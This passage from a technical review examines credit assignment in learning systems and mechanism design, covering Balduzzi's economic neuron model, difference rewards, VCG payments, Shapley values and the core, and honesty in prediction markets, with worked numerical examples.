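Both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation in Corollary 6. At a weight of 1, the expected utility is 0.5, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. At a weight of 0, the neuron never fires, so the expected utility is 0, which the weight encodes correctly. A neuron that starts with a weight of 0.4 will reach 1, while one that starts at 0.2 will stop firing permanently, although a weight of 1 would give it a higher expected utility. Theorem 5 selects the weight of 1, but the learning rule guarantees only that the neuron will reach one of the two solutions.

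The outcome depends partly on the cost. Under the entropy cost, an idle weight drifts towards $1/e$, or about 0.37, which is enough to cross the threshold in this example but would not be if the threshold were 0.4.

Balduzzi acknowledges that a neuron may never learn that firing on certain inputs brings high utility. Balduzzi and Besserve consider this a defect in an isolated learner but a possible advantage in a large population, because neurons that start differently will specialise in different inputs. Their measure of error penalises a neuron for firing before a bad outcome, but not for staying silent before a good one.

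### The assumption of no nasty surprises

Raising a weight can make the neuron fire on inputs that it previously ignored, and some of these may have low utility. The slope of the score doesn't reflect this in advance, because the factor $f$ excludes the utility of inputs on which the neuron is silent. Balduzzi bounds the loss from these inputs with an assumption he calls "no nasty surprises". Suppose the score has a positive slope $\Delta$ in one weight. The assumption requires that, for some small increase in the weight, the newly admitted inputs contribute an average utility greater than $-\Delta$. A sufficiently small update then always improves the neuron's score.

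In another invented example, the assumption fails. A neuron has one input that is always on and another that is on half the time. Firing has utility 1 when the second input is off and −2 when it is on. The second weight is fixed at −0.5, the threshold is still 0.3, $\eta$ is still 2 and the cost is still squared. If the first weight is between 0.3 and 0.8, the neuron fires only when the second input is off, and if it is above 0.8, the neuron always fires.

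Just below 0.8, the slope of the score in the first weight is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so the update raises the weight. Once the weight passes 0.8, the bad situation contributes $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$, and the slope drops to −0.9. The update therefore pushes the weight back and forth across 0.8. The score is highest there, but 0.8 doesn't encode the neuron's expected utility. If the neuron fires only in the good situation, the weight that encodes its expected utility is 1, but a weight of 1 would make it fire in both situations. If it fires in both, the weight would have to be −1, which would stop it from firing.

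Balduzzi suggests avoiding such cases by choosing a better-behaved utility, or by letting the neuron adjust $\eta$ when a weight keeps jumping. The second remedy works in this example because, with $\eta = 1.5$, the weight can settle at 0.75, which is below the second firing threshold and equals $\eta$ times the expected utility of 0.5. He doesn't develop a rule for the adjustment or prove that one always exists.

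### An externality at the firing threshold

If a small change in one weight leaves the neuron firing on the same inputs, the other synapses' payments stay the same, because that weight affects them only through $f$. The externality is then zero, so a synapse that improves its own payment improves the neuron's score by an equal amount. Synapses can harm one another only when a change makes the neuron start or stop firing on some input.

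In a third invented case, a neuron has two inputs that are always on, and the utility is always 1. The synapses share the threshold of 0.3 equally. With $\eta = 0.5$, the squared cost of each weight is $w^2$. The second weight is −0.2. When the first weight is 0.4, the total input is 0.2 and the neuron is silent. Raising the first weight to 0.6 brings the total to 0.4, so the neuron fires.

| | First weight 0.4 | First weight 0.6 | Change |
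|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to first synapse | −0.16 | 0.09 | +0.25 |
| Payment to second synapse | −0.04 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Neuron's score | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The first synapse gains 0.25 after paying for its larger weight. The second loses 0.35 because its negative weight now counts against it and it must pay its share of the threshold. The payments add up exactly to the neuron's score, but the change that benefits the first synapse lowers that score. If each synapse paid the whole threshold, as in the printed formula, the payments would total −0.60 after the change instead of −0.30.

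Balduzzi's update rule wouldn't make this change. While the neuron is silent, the rule contains only the cost term, so it lowers the first weight, whereas a trader who compared the two payments would raise it. In this respect, calling a synapse a rational trader overstates what the learning rule does.

The trader's choice also has some benefit for the neuron. It causes an initial loss of 0.10, but once the neuron fires, the update rule moves both weights to 0.5, where the score is 0.20. Under the update rule alone, the neuron would have stayed silent.

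### How useful is a neuron to the others?

A motor neuron might receive a reward signal that directly reflects the animal's success. Neurons further from the action need another source of utility. Balduzzi proposes that each one estimate its usefulness to other neurons and treat the estimate as its reward. For a neuron $j$ with connections to neurons $k$, he defines usefulness as

$$V_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,x_j x_k,$$

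where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. If a neuron has outgoing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 and fires together with the first two receivers but not the third, its usefulness at that moment is 0.8. Corollary 6 is the justification, since each of those weights encodes the utility that the receiver expects when both neurons fire.

Balduzzi's sum of outgoing weights can differ from the neuron's marginal contribution, even if every weight is faithful. Under the squared cost, a receiver with an incoming weight of $w = \eta v$ earns $wv$ from that input and pays $w^2/2\eta$ for it. If the input is removed and the receiver's firing doesn't change, the receiver loses the difference, $w^2/2\eta$. So one outgoing weight of 0.6 is worth twice as much as two of 0.3, although both give a usefulness of 0.6. An inhibitory weight of −0.6 counts as harmful in the sum, but the receiver would lose as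 much by losing that input as by losing one with a weight of +0.6.

Balduzzi and Besserve had earlier used a measure called efficacy, which is the receiver's expected reward when the sending neuron fires minus its expected reward when that neuron is silent. This is closer to a marginal contribution, but it compares different occasions instead of removing the neuron. A neuron that adds nothing could score well just because it tends to fire at the same time as a helpful one.

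Neurons can't calculate their usefulness in either sense, because they have no access to the utilities of their receivers. Balduzzi therefore gives each neuron feedback connections from the neurons it sends to, and uses the weighted sum of their spikes as its utility. The feedback weights are adjustable too:

$$\Delta w^{\text{fb}}_{kj} \propto \Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i - \tau\Big)x_j x_k - \text{cost term}.$$

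A feedback weight grows when neurons $j$ and $k$ fire together and $j$'s forward input is well above its threshold, so the learning rule adjusts the neuron's measure of success at the same time as its behaviour.

Corollary 7 gives the error in this substitute. With the cost function from before, the difference between usefulness and feedback is

$$\sum_k x_j x_k\Big[G\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu_k x_j x_k]\big) - G\big(\mathbb{E}[(\textstyle\sum_i w_{ij}x_i)\,x_j x_k]\big)\Big].$$

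The first term is the weight from $j$ to $k$, which depends on the receiver's utility. The second is the feedback weight, which depends on the sender's forward input. The estimate is good when those two quantities are similar, but the rule does not ensure that they are. The corollary leaves out the threshold that appears in the update rule.

The forward and feedback weights can have opposite signs. Suppose two neurons fire together on 20% of steps, the sender's forward input averages 0.4 on those steps, and $\eta$ is 2. If the receiver's utility is 1 each time, the forward weight is 0.4 and the feedback weight is 0.16. If the receiver's utility is −1, the forward weight is −0.4, but the feedback weight is still 0.16. The feedback therefore reflects that the receiver fired, but not whether firing brought it utility. It becomes informative only if the receiver has already learned to fire mainly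 on inputs that bring it utility.

The rule resembles attention-gated reinforcement learning, an earlier model whose average weight changes match those of backpropagation. That model multiplies the feedback by a broadcast reward signal, which Balduzzi removes to study feedback alone. He also changes the cost term, and he doesn't prove that the match with backpropagation still holds after both changes.

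### Tests on two visual tasks

Balduzzi tested the idea on two simulated networks. In the first, the tracker, a target moved along the edge of the visual field, and the network had to anticipate where it was going and determine which direction it had come from. The tracker had a 20 × 20 grid of sensory neurons, two intermediate layers of 100 neurons each, and a motor layer with eight areas of ten neurons each. One intermediate layer received the sensory signals after a delay, so the network could compare the target's present and past positions. The second network, the foveator, lacked this delayed layer and had to move the centre of its vision onto an object at the edge.

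Only the motor neurons received a reward, which was 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. The intermediate neurons learned from feedback. For comparison, Balduzzi ran versions in which only the motor layer could learn.

| Network | What learned | Correct responses (%) | Correct responses per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Motor layer only | 95 | 243 |
| Tracker | All layers | 98 | 672 |
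| Foveator | Motor layer only | 93 | 80 |
| Foveator | All layers | 95 | 207 |

Learning in the intermediate layers made little difference to accuracy, which was already high, but it made the networks respond much more often. With it, the tracker produced 2.8 times as many correct responses and the foveator 2.6 times as many. An actuator moved only after receiving more than ten spikes, so the trained layers were apparently better at making the motor neurons fire together.

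The tracker's weights also showed that the undelayed intermediate layer had learned the targets' trajectories and the delayed layer had learned their starting points. When Balduzzi set the delay to zero, performance fell almost to chance. Averaged over 20 runs, the weights along feedback paths were almost identical to those along forward paths, which suggests that the error in Corollary 7 was small on these tasks. However, these were averages over whole motor areas, so they don't show how accurate the estimate was for any individual neuron.

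Balduzzi calls the tasks easy and presents the networks as a proof of principle. The results show that neurons without a direct reward can learn something useful from this kind of feedback, but they don't isolate the reason. The comparison networks had no learning in their intermediate layers, and he didn't test the same networks with backpropagation, a broadcast reward, or a Hebbian rule that ignored feedback, any of which might also have increased the number of responses.

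The simulated neurons also differ from those in the theorem. Each has a voltage that carries over from one step to the next and a fading record of its recent spikes. Instead of charging a continuous cost, the simulations periodically set a fixed number of the strongest synapses in each layer to 1 and remove the rest. A weight of 1 then means only that a synapse ranked among the strongest, and it need not correspond to any particular expected utility. The results therefore support the general approach more than they support Theorem 5.

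### Payments that travel back along the axon

Balduzzi mentions another way neurons might estimate their usefulness, which Harris (2008) proposed in *Stability of the fittest*. When a neuron's output synapses grow stronger, a signal would travel backward along the axon and stabilise recent changes at the neuron's inputs. Such backward signals are essential while the nervous system develops. During learning, many input synapses would change temporarily, and the changes that made the neuron more valuable to its receivers would last.

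Lewis and Harris developed the idea into a "neural marketplace", in which a few consumer neurons receive explicit error signals and many producer neurons compete to supply them with information in return for payments along the axon. Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* that the model defines a neuron's worth as its marginal contribution, which is the increase in the network's loss if the neuron is removed. A neuron can estimate this from the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Unlike Balduzzi's sum, this estimate gives credit for inhibitory connections and favours one strong connection over several weak ones. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues note that Lewis and Harris didn't study when all neurons would choose their best actions at once.

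Payments carried by chemical signals travelling backward along axons would arrive slowly. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that puts their speed at about 1.3 micrometres per second. At that speed, a signal takes about two minutes to cover a typical distance between connected cortical neurons. If a new image arrives every 200 milliseconds, as in the paper's simulations, about 600 images pass before the signal arrives.

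A synapse could bridge the gap with an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical record of its recent activity. The usual trace fades exponentially, so it favours the latest activity and mixes the relevant event with everything that came after. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues instead pass the record through a chain of chemical stages, so that the trace peaks at a chosen delay. More stages make the peak narrower.

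On MNIST (handwritten digits), an ordinary trace worked with delays of up to two seconds but failed at four, while the chain kept accuracy high up to ten seconds. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the ordinary trace lost accuracy at every delay. In a simplified Space Invaders, even the best chain achieved at most half the performance of a perfect memory. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues also report that the chains can support learning when delays of two minutes accumulate from layer to layer.

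These simulations calculate the correct error signal and deliver it late, so they test the effect of the delay but not whether a payment along the axon would measure a neuron's worth. Harris's mechanism may also need less precise timing, because it links a lasting change in the outputs to recent changes in the inputs, without matching each payment to a single event.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues come closer to testing the economic idea. In their network, each neuron controls its incoming weights, and its local score is the same square-root measure of its outgoing weights. They call this score the attention the neuron receives from the next layer. Neurons in the last layer instead minimise the network's loss.

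This local score leads to a rule much like backpropagation. Let $g_k$ be the signal at receiver $k$ on one example, where a positive value means that the receiver's input should increase. The receiver changes its incoming weight by $g_k$ times the sender's activity. If the sender slightly increases its activity by $\varepsilon$, each outgoing weight $w_k$ changes by an additional $g_k\varepsilon$, and the sum of the squared weights changes by approximately

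$$2\varepsilon \sum_k w_k g_k.$$

That sum is the signal backpropagation would send to the neuron, so raising the neuron's activity attracts more weight in the same cases where backpropagation would raise it. The full rule also rescales each neuron's signal to limit the size of its updates, so it matches backpropagation exactly only under special conditions. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, following the rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no neuron can raise its score by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that each neuron's behaviour depends only on its immediate gain.

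They report results comparable to backpropagation on the image-classification benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same network designs. Their rule did better than plain backpropagation on a task that tests whether a network forgets earlier digits while learning new ones. They argue that earlier multi-agent models of neurons had not scaled to deep networks. Kickback, a later rule by Balduzzi and colleagues, had reached three hidden layers, but only with two outputs.

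Part of this advantage comes from giving the neurons less to learn. In the earlier models, each neuron had to learn its best response to the others. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues derived the best response mathematically and built it into every neuron from the start of training.

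## Can credit shares add up to the global score and keep components honest?

In the two-synapse example, the credit shares added up exactly to the neuron's score, yet a change that benefited the first synapse made the neuron worse off. Making shares sum to the total is a separate requirement from giving each component the right incentive, and a scheme that meets one often fails the other.

Suppose components A and B each see a separate toss of a fair coin and record it as 0 or 1. The outcome to forecast is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each component either reports its bit or stays silent, and the designer calculates the forecast from the reports. With one report or none, the best forecast is 0.5, which has a log score of −0.693. With both reports, the forecast is certain and scores 0. The two reports together improve the score by 0.693 nats,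 but neither improves it alone.

| Scheme | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Shapley value | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Successive improvement, A first | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Each component's marginal contribution is the whole improvement, because removing either one eliminates it. The Shapley value averages the amount a component adds across every order in which the components could arrive. Successive improvement uses only the actual order and credits each component with the change its report makes.

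Now suppose that looking at the coin costs A 0.5 and B 0.1, in the same units as the score. Both should look, since the improvement of 0.693 exceeds their combined cost of 0.6. But A's Shapley value of 0.347 doesn't cover its cost, so A won't look, and payment by successive improvement gives A nothing if it reports first. Paying each component its marginal contribution gets both to look, but the designer then pays 1.386 for an improvement worth 0.693. A designer who knew the costs could cover both by splitting the 0.693 into 0.55 for A and 0.143 for B. Choosing such a split is difficult when the designer can't see the components' costs or efforts.

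### Holmström's theorem on teams

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that this difficulty is general for teams whose members choose their effort privately. Suppose two workers exert efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$. Their joint output is $y = e_1 + e_2$, and worker $i$ bears a private cost of $e_i^2/2$. The manager sees only the output and divides all of it between the workers.

With equal shares, the first worker maximises $(e_1+e_2)/2 - e_1^2/2$. Another unit of effort earns the worker half a unit of output, so the worker stops at $e_1 = 0.5$, and the second worker also chooses 0.5. Output is 1, the costs are 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75. If each worked until another unit of effort cost as much as it produced, both would choose an effort of 1. Output would be 2, the costs 0.5 each, and the surplus 1. Unequal shares lower the surplus further. For example, an 80% to 20% split produces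 efforts of 0.8 and 0.2 and a surplus of 0.66.

If two workers' shares $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are smooth and always add up to the output $y$, their slopes add up to 1. Efficient effort requires each worker to receive the full value of an extra unit of output, so each slope would have to be 1. The slopes would then add up to 2, so no such rule can lead both workers to choose efficient effort. Holmström's theorem also covers rules with jumps, such as bonuses for reaching a target.

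His remedy is an outsider who absorbs any difference between output and total payments. Suppose each worker receives $y - 1$. Each gains the full value of any extra output, so both choose an effort of 1. The two payments of 1 then add up to the output of 2, but payments equal output only at this efficient output level. If one worker cuts effort to 0.5, output falls to 1.5, each worker receives 0.5, and the outsider keeps the remaining 0.5.

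The conflict disappears when components have no private costs. If two components each receive half of the global score, the shares add up, and any change that raises one component's share also raises the global score. Half the score is too weak an incentive only when a component weighs it against a cost that it bears in full. Each of Balduzzi's synapses bears such a cost, which grows with the square of its weight. If 100 synapses divided the neuron's reward equally but each still bore its full cost, each weight would settle at a hundredth of its proper value, as long as the neuron kept firing on the same inputs.

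### Groves payments

Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how to make components report private costs honestly. His scheme pays each component the value that the chosen plan has for the others, minus an amount that the component's report cannot affect. In the best-known version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, that amount is the highest total value the others could have achieved without the component.

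In the coin example, the designer asks both components for their costs and has them look if the reported total is below 0.693. A's payment is then 0.693 minus B's reported cost. If B reports 0.1, A receives 0.593 when they look and nothing otherwise. A's own report affects only whether they look. If A's true cost is 0.5, an honest report gains A 0.093. Reporting 0.55 changes nothing, but reporting 0.65 stops them from looking, and A loses the gain. If A's true cost were 0.62, an honest report would correctly stop them from looking, while a false report of 0.5 would leave A with a loss of 0.027. The same reasoning applies whatever cost B reports, so reporting costs honestly is a dominant strategy.

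The drawback is that the budget doesn't balance. A receives 0.593 and B receives 0.193, a total of 0.786. This exceeds the value of the improvement by 0.093, an amount equal to the plan's net gain, and the designer must cover the difference.

In other problems the same mechanism collects money. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents*, consider agents who must agree on a common decision $x$ that minimises the sum of their costs. Let $f_i$ be agent $i$'s true cost function, $v_j$ the cost function that agent $j$ reports, and $x^*$ the decision that minimises the reported total. Agent $i$ pays

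$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*) - \min_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x).$$

This is agent $i$'s externality, the extra cost that its presence imposes on the others. Adding the payment to the agent's own cost gives $f_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*)$, less a term that the agent can't influence. The mechanism minimises that sum if the agent reports $f_i$, so no other report can give the agent a lower total.

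Suppose one agent has a cost of $x^2$ and another a cost of $(x-2)^2$. The best compromise is $x = 1$, where each agent pays 1 and the centre collects 2. If the first agent exaggerates by reporting $(x+1)^2$, the decision moves to 0.5 and its own cost falls from 1 to 0.25, but its payment rises from 1 to 2.25. The centre can't refund the money in proportion to what each agent paid, because the agents would take the refund into account when choosing their reports.

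Zhong and Angeli note that alternatives called Nash mechanisms balance the budget, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy under them. Their own distributed version of VCG runs the optimisation once with all agents and once without each agent, so $N$ agents need $N+1$ runs. It guarantees honesty only asymptotically, as the number of optimisation steps grows.

The VCG guarantee covers private costs but not the bits, for which honesty is only an equilibrium. Suppose A's payment depends on the actual log score of the final forecast. If B reports its bit honestly, A does best to report honestly too. But if B always reports the opposite of what it saw, honest reporting by A would make the forecast certain and wrong, so A should reverse its bit too. The difference is that A's bit affects how useful B's report is, while A's cost affects only A.

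### Difference rewards

When components choose actions rather than report costs, a similar subtraction gives a difference reward. Let $z_i$ be component $i$'s action, $z_{-i}$ the actions of all the others, and $c_i$ a fixed default action. The reward is

$$D_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i}).$$

This is the marginal contribution again, used as a training signal. The second term doesn't contain $z_i$. If component $i$ changes its action to $z_i'$ while the others keep theirs, that term cancels and

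$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

When a component changes its action, its local score changes by exactly as much as the global score. The local score is therefore aligned with the global score for changes of any size, whatever the other components are doing. The same proof works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the component's own action.

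Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system with this kind of alignment "factored". They warn against a weaker condition, that any change which benefits every component should also benefit the system. Local scores that add up to the global score always meet this condition, because if every term rises, so does the sum. But a change that benefits only one component can still lower the global score, as with the two synapses.

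One might hope to choose the subtracted terms so that the rewards add up as well. With two components, each receiving the full global score minus a term that depends only on the other's action, this requires

$$G(z_A, z_B) = h_A(z_B) + h_B(z_A).$$

Then the gain from A's report would have to be the same whether or not B reports. In the coin example, the gain is 0 if B does not report and 0.693 if B does, so no choice of terms works. With more components, the rewards can add up to the global score only if that score is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one component.

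Alignment doesn't guarantee that the components will find the best joint action either. If A and B are both silent, neither can improve the score by reporting alone, so both difference rewards stay at 0 and silence is an equilibrium.

Nor is alignment enough for a component to learn easily. Wolpert and colleagues add a second criterion, learnability, which measures how strongly a component's score responds to its own action compared with the actions of the others:

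$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i} g_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}} g_i \rVert}.$$

Rewarding every component with the global score aligns them perfectly with the global objective, but in a large system each component has trouble learning from that score because its own effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of the others. Subtracting the global score recalculated with the component's action replaced by a default removes much of what the others contribute.

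They tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors, and the global score for a week is the sum of the seven nights' values. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night, based on its own past visits, and usually chose a night with a high estimate. The researchers compared three rewards: the global score, an equal share of the night's value among its visitors, and the difference reward, with staying away as the default. The table gives the result of a typical run after 2,000 weeks.

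| Reward | Global score per week |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| Global score | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 |

With the difference reward, six agents came to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 came on the seventh. This is the best possible arrangement because, with this many customers, one night has to be overcrowded so that the other six are not. With equal shares, the agents spread evenly, at about 24 a night.

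Suppose one of the 132 agents switches to a night that already has six visitors. The night's value falls from 2.207 to 2.180, but the newcomer's equal share rises from almost nothing to 0.311, while the six original visitors lose 0.339 between them. Equal shares therefore reward a move that lowers the global score by 0.027, whereas the agent's difference reward falls by that same amount.

The equal shares add up to the global score every week. In the best arrangement, the difference rewards of all 168 agents add up to about 1.2, less than a tenth of the global score. In the coin example, they added up to twice the total.

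Agents that received the global score also reached the optimum, but took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents that received the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times more learnable. It was also easier to calculate, since each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night.

The default action need not be the component's absence. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the reward is easiest to learn from when it is the global score minus the average global score over the component's possible actions. They tested this on measuring devices with fixed errors, where one agent per device decided whether to include it in an average so that the errors would cancel. With 100 agents and 200 time steps, this reward gave the best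 results, a simple greedy search came second, and agents that received only the global score did poorly. With 1,000 agents, the gap between this reward and the greedy search grew to a factor of about 20.

These experiments use problems in which one agent's action hardly changes what the others do later. If A's action leads B to act differently, replacing only A's action leaves its effect on B in the comparison. Wolpert and colleagues therefore replace everything the component affected. They don't rerun the system to find out what would have happened, so they can calculate the reward without a model of its dynamics, but they need to know what each component affects.

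### Shapley values and the core

The Shapley value has a strong claim to being fair. For $n$ components and a function $v(S)$ that gives the score a group $S$ would achieve on its own, component $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{those before } i \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\right].$$

Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, list the four properties that single out this formula:

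- The values add up to the total.
- Components that contribute equally receive equal values.
- If the group scores are a weighted sum of two sets of scores, the values are the same weighted sum.
- Adding a component that contributes nothing leaves the others' values unchanged.

All four properties take the function $v$ as given, so none of them covers what a component would do to change it. Harris and colleagues note that the Shapley value is generally not an equilibrium way of allocating credit.

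For instance, suppose A can report either its coin or another clue, which matches the outcome 95% of the time but makes B's coin useless. The clue improves the forecast by 0.495 nats, with or without B. If A switches to the clue, the Shapley values change as follows.

| | A reports its coin | A reports the clue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's Shapley value | 0.347 | 0.495 | +0.148 |
| B's Shapley value | 0.347 | 0 | −0.347 |
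| Global improvement | 0.693 | 0.495 | −0.199 |

A gains from the switch under the Shapley value because half of its credit comes from the order in which it arrives first, where its coin is worthless. If A were scored by its marginal contribution instead, switching would lower its score from 0.693 to 0.495, so it would keep reporting the coin.

A component can also gain credit by submitting the same report under two names. If A and B see the same bit and that bit alone determines the outcome, each has a Shapley value of 0.347. If A reports under two names, there are three identical contributors with a value of 0.231 each, so A receives 0.462 without improving the forecast. Scoring by marginal contribution would remove this gain, but it would also give A and B no credit for reporting the bit, since any one report is enough and each marginal contribution is therefore 0.

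Harris and colleagues prefer the core, which requires that every group receive at least as much as it could earn alone. In the coin example, any split of the 0.693 into two non-negative shares meets this requirement, including one that gives A everything. When two components see the same decisive bit, no split meets it, because each component would need the full 0.693. In such cases, the least core minimizes the largest shortfall. Here it gives each component half, which leaves each 0.347 short.

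They apply the idea to dividing credit among web pages that a language model consults to answer a question. A group of pages earns 1 if the model can answer from those pages alone and 0 otherwise. In their synthetic data set, either a single "gold" page or a combination of two to ten other pages is enough to answer each question. Each of these two routes earns 1 on its own, but they must share a total credit of 1, so the smallest possible shortfall is 0.5. In an example with ten pages, their method reached that value after 30 to 60 calls to the model, while an earlier random-sampling method needed about 1,000. With 32 pages from a public benchmark, both methods left an estimated shortfall of about 0.64. More computation wouldn't remove the shortfall if several separate groups of pages are each enough to answer the question.

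The shares also depend heavily on the estimated group scores. Suppose that answering a question requires all of the first 16 pages out of 32, but the judge also accepts any group that contains all of the last 16. It misjudges only about one group in 65,000, yet the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to 0.5. (The printed formula for this example has "and" where the result requires "or".) On the public benchmark, the random-sampling method gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant pages, because groups that included them sometimes happened to produce a correct answer. In every case the shares added up to 1. The experiments test how efficiently software can calculate stable shares, but not how the pages' creators would respond to them.

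### Paying for each improvement

Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays each trader the new score minus the old one, does produce payments that add up. If $r_t$ is the shared forecast after trade $t$ and $s(r_t)$ is its score, the intermediate scores cancel over $n$ trades:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ s(r_t) - s(r_{t-1}) \right] = s(r_n) - s(r_0).$$

The credit shares add up to exactly the improvement in the forecast. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) points out that honesty is the best choice for a trader who considers only the current trade. It may not be the best choice for a trader who has another turn later.

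Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, found that the result depends on how the traders' private signals are related. They assume that traders care only about expected profit, take turns in a known order, and know the joint probabilities of all the signals and outcomes.

Signals are conditionally independent if they are independent once the outcome is known, so that $P(a,b \mid y) = P(a \mid y)\,P(b \mid y)$. For example, suppose two sensors each detect rain correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. If the chance of rain is 0.5, the first report gains 0.193 nats on average and the second gains only 0.126, because it partly repeats the first. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are informative and conditionally independent, betting honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium, however many turns the traders have.

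Signals are unconditionally independent if $P(a,b) = P(a)\,P(b)$, meaning that when the outcome is unknown, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the other. The two coins are an example, as are votes in an election if voters decide separately and the outcome depends on all of them. Informative signals can't be independent both with and without knowledge of the outcome. Two good rain sensors tend to agree, so they are dependent until the outcome is known. The two coins become dependent once it is known, because the outcome and one coin together determine the other.

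Fair coins don't produce the payments in the first table if the market posts only probabilities. After seeing its bit, A still believes that the chance of a 1 is 0.5, so it leaves the price at 0.5. B learns nothing from this and does the same. Both payments are zero, and they still add up to the improvement, which is also zero.

Suppose instead that each coin lands on 1 with probability 0.6. The market starts at 0.48, and A's honest forecast is 0.4 if it saw a 1 and 0.6 if it saw a 0, so B can now read A's bit from the price. If A bets honestly and B bets next, A gains 0.019 nats on average and B gains 0.673. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that bettors are tempted to bluff because the second bettor effectively sees both signals, which is especially valuable when the signals complement each other.

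If A has turns both before and after B, it can get the 0.673 for itself by leaving the price alone until B has bet. It can do even better if B trusts the price. When A sees a 1, it can bet as if it had seen a 0. B then becomes certain of the wrong outcome and moves the probability of the right one to zero. Under the logarithmic rule, A's profit from correcting that error is unlimited. Honest betting therefore can't be an equilibrium, because if B expected honesty, A would profit by misleading B.

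Chen and colleagues prove this more generally for unconditionally independent signals, provided each trader's signal always matters to the final forecast. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. They suggest discounting later payments to encourage early honesty, and prove that the price then approaches the fully informed forecast at an exponential rate. But the discounted payments no longer add up to the full improvement.

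Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, show that waiting is the typical result when the number of turns is finite. In every equilibrium with unconditionally independent signals, a trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. The theorem assumes that different signals always lead a trader to different forecasts, whatever the trader believes about the others. The coin example illustrates the motive for waiting but falls outside the theorem, because a component that believed the other coin was fair would post 0.5 either way. Gao and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Jian and Sami in which people who knew the trading order in advance behaved as the earlier theory predicted.

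*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) covers signals that are independent in neither sense. Traders rush to reveal signals that are substitutes, meaning each is worth less to someone who has the others, and delay as long as possible when the signals are complements, meaning each is worth more. Both results require strict forms of these definitions, and both have converses. For instance, if the signals aren't strong substitutes, there is some order of trading in which no equilibrium reveals everything immediately. Chen and Waggoner also show that some sets of signals can't be made into substitutes by changing the scoring rule.

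Even without bluffing, participants may not understand what the price reveals. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had language models trade in 1,772 markets under the logarithmic rule. Each market had three traders, whose signals together determined the answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions satisfied separability, a condition that excludes cases like the fair coins, where everyone can agree on a price that their combined information would change. In theory, rational traders then reach the right answer in every equilibrium, whether or not they plan ahead.

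In the two easier kinds of market, the median final price gave the correct answer a probability close to 1. It was 0.73 in a harder kind and 0.5 in the hardest, a version of a logic puzzle that requires several steps of reasoning about what others know. Telling the models to maximise their profits over all future rounds made no significant difference. They withheld information in their public messages, but they became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market had further rounds to run, so the withholding doesn't look planned. In another 576 markets in April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the three easier kinds. On the hardest kind they failed about as often, though they tended to stay near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. A payment rule can reward traders for improving the forecast, but they still have to work out how to improve it.

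### Training signals need no budget

Requiring the shares to add up makes sense when they are paid in money. A firm can't pay its workers more than it earns for long, and a platform that promises creators a fixed part of its revenue has to divide that amount among them. A training signal is only a number that determines how a component changes, so the designer can credit A and B with 0.693 nats each, even if the sum exceeds the global score.

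Holmström's outsider therefore needs no money in a learning system. The designer can credit every component with the full effect of its action on the global score, whether the credits add up to twice the total, as with the coins, or to less than a tenth of it, as at the bar. The designer also chooses the components' penalties, and can include them in the global score so that no component has a private reason to hold back. In simple gradient training, adding a constant to a component's score changes nothing, and multiplying the score by a positive constant changes only the size of the component's steps, so a component trained on half the global score will move in the same direction as one trained on all of it.

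Even when credit shares don't have to add up to the global score, they can be hard to compute. A difference reward depends on what the global score would be if a component's action were replaced, which can mean one extra evaluation per component. In the bar problem, each agent could calculate its reward from the attendance on a single night, because the global score was a sum over nights. No such count is available for a component whose output passes through many others before it affects the score.

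## What if a component's report changes the outcome it is scored on?

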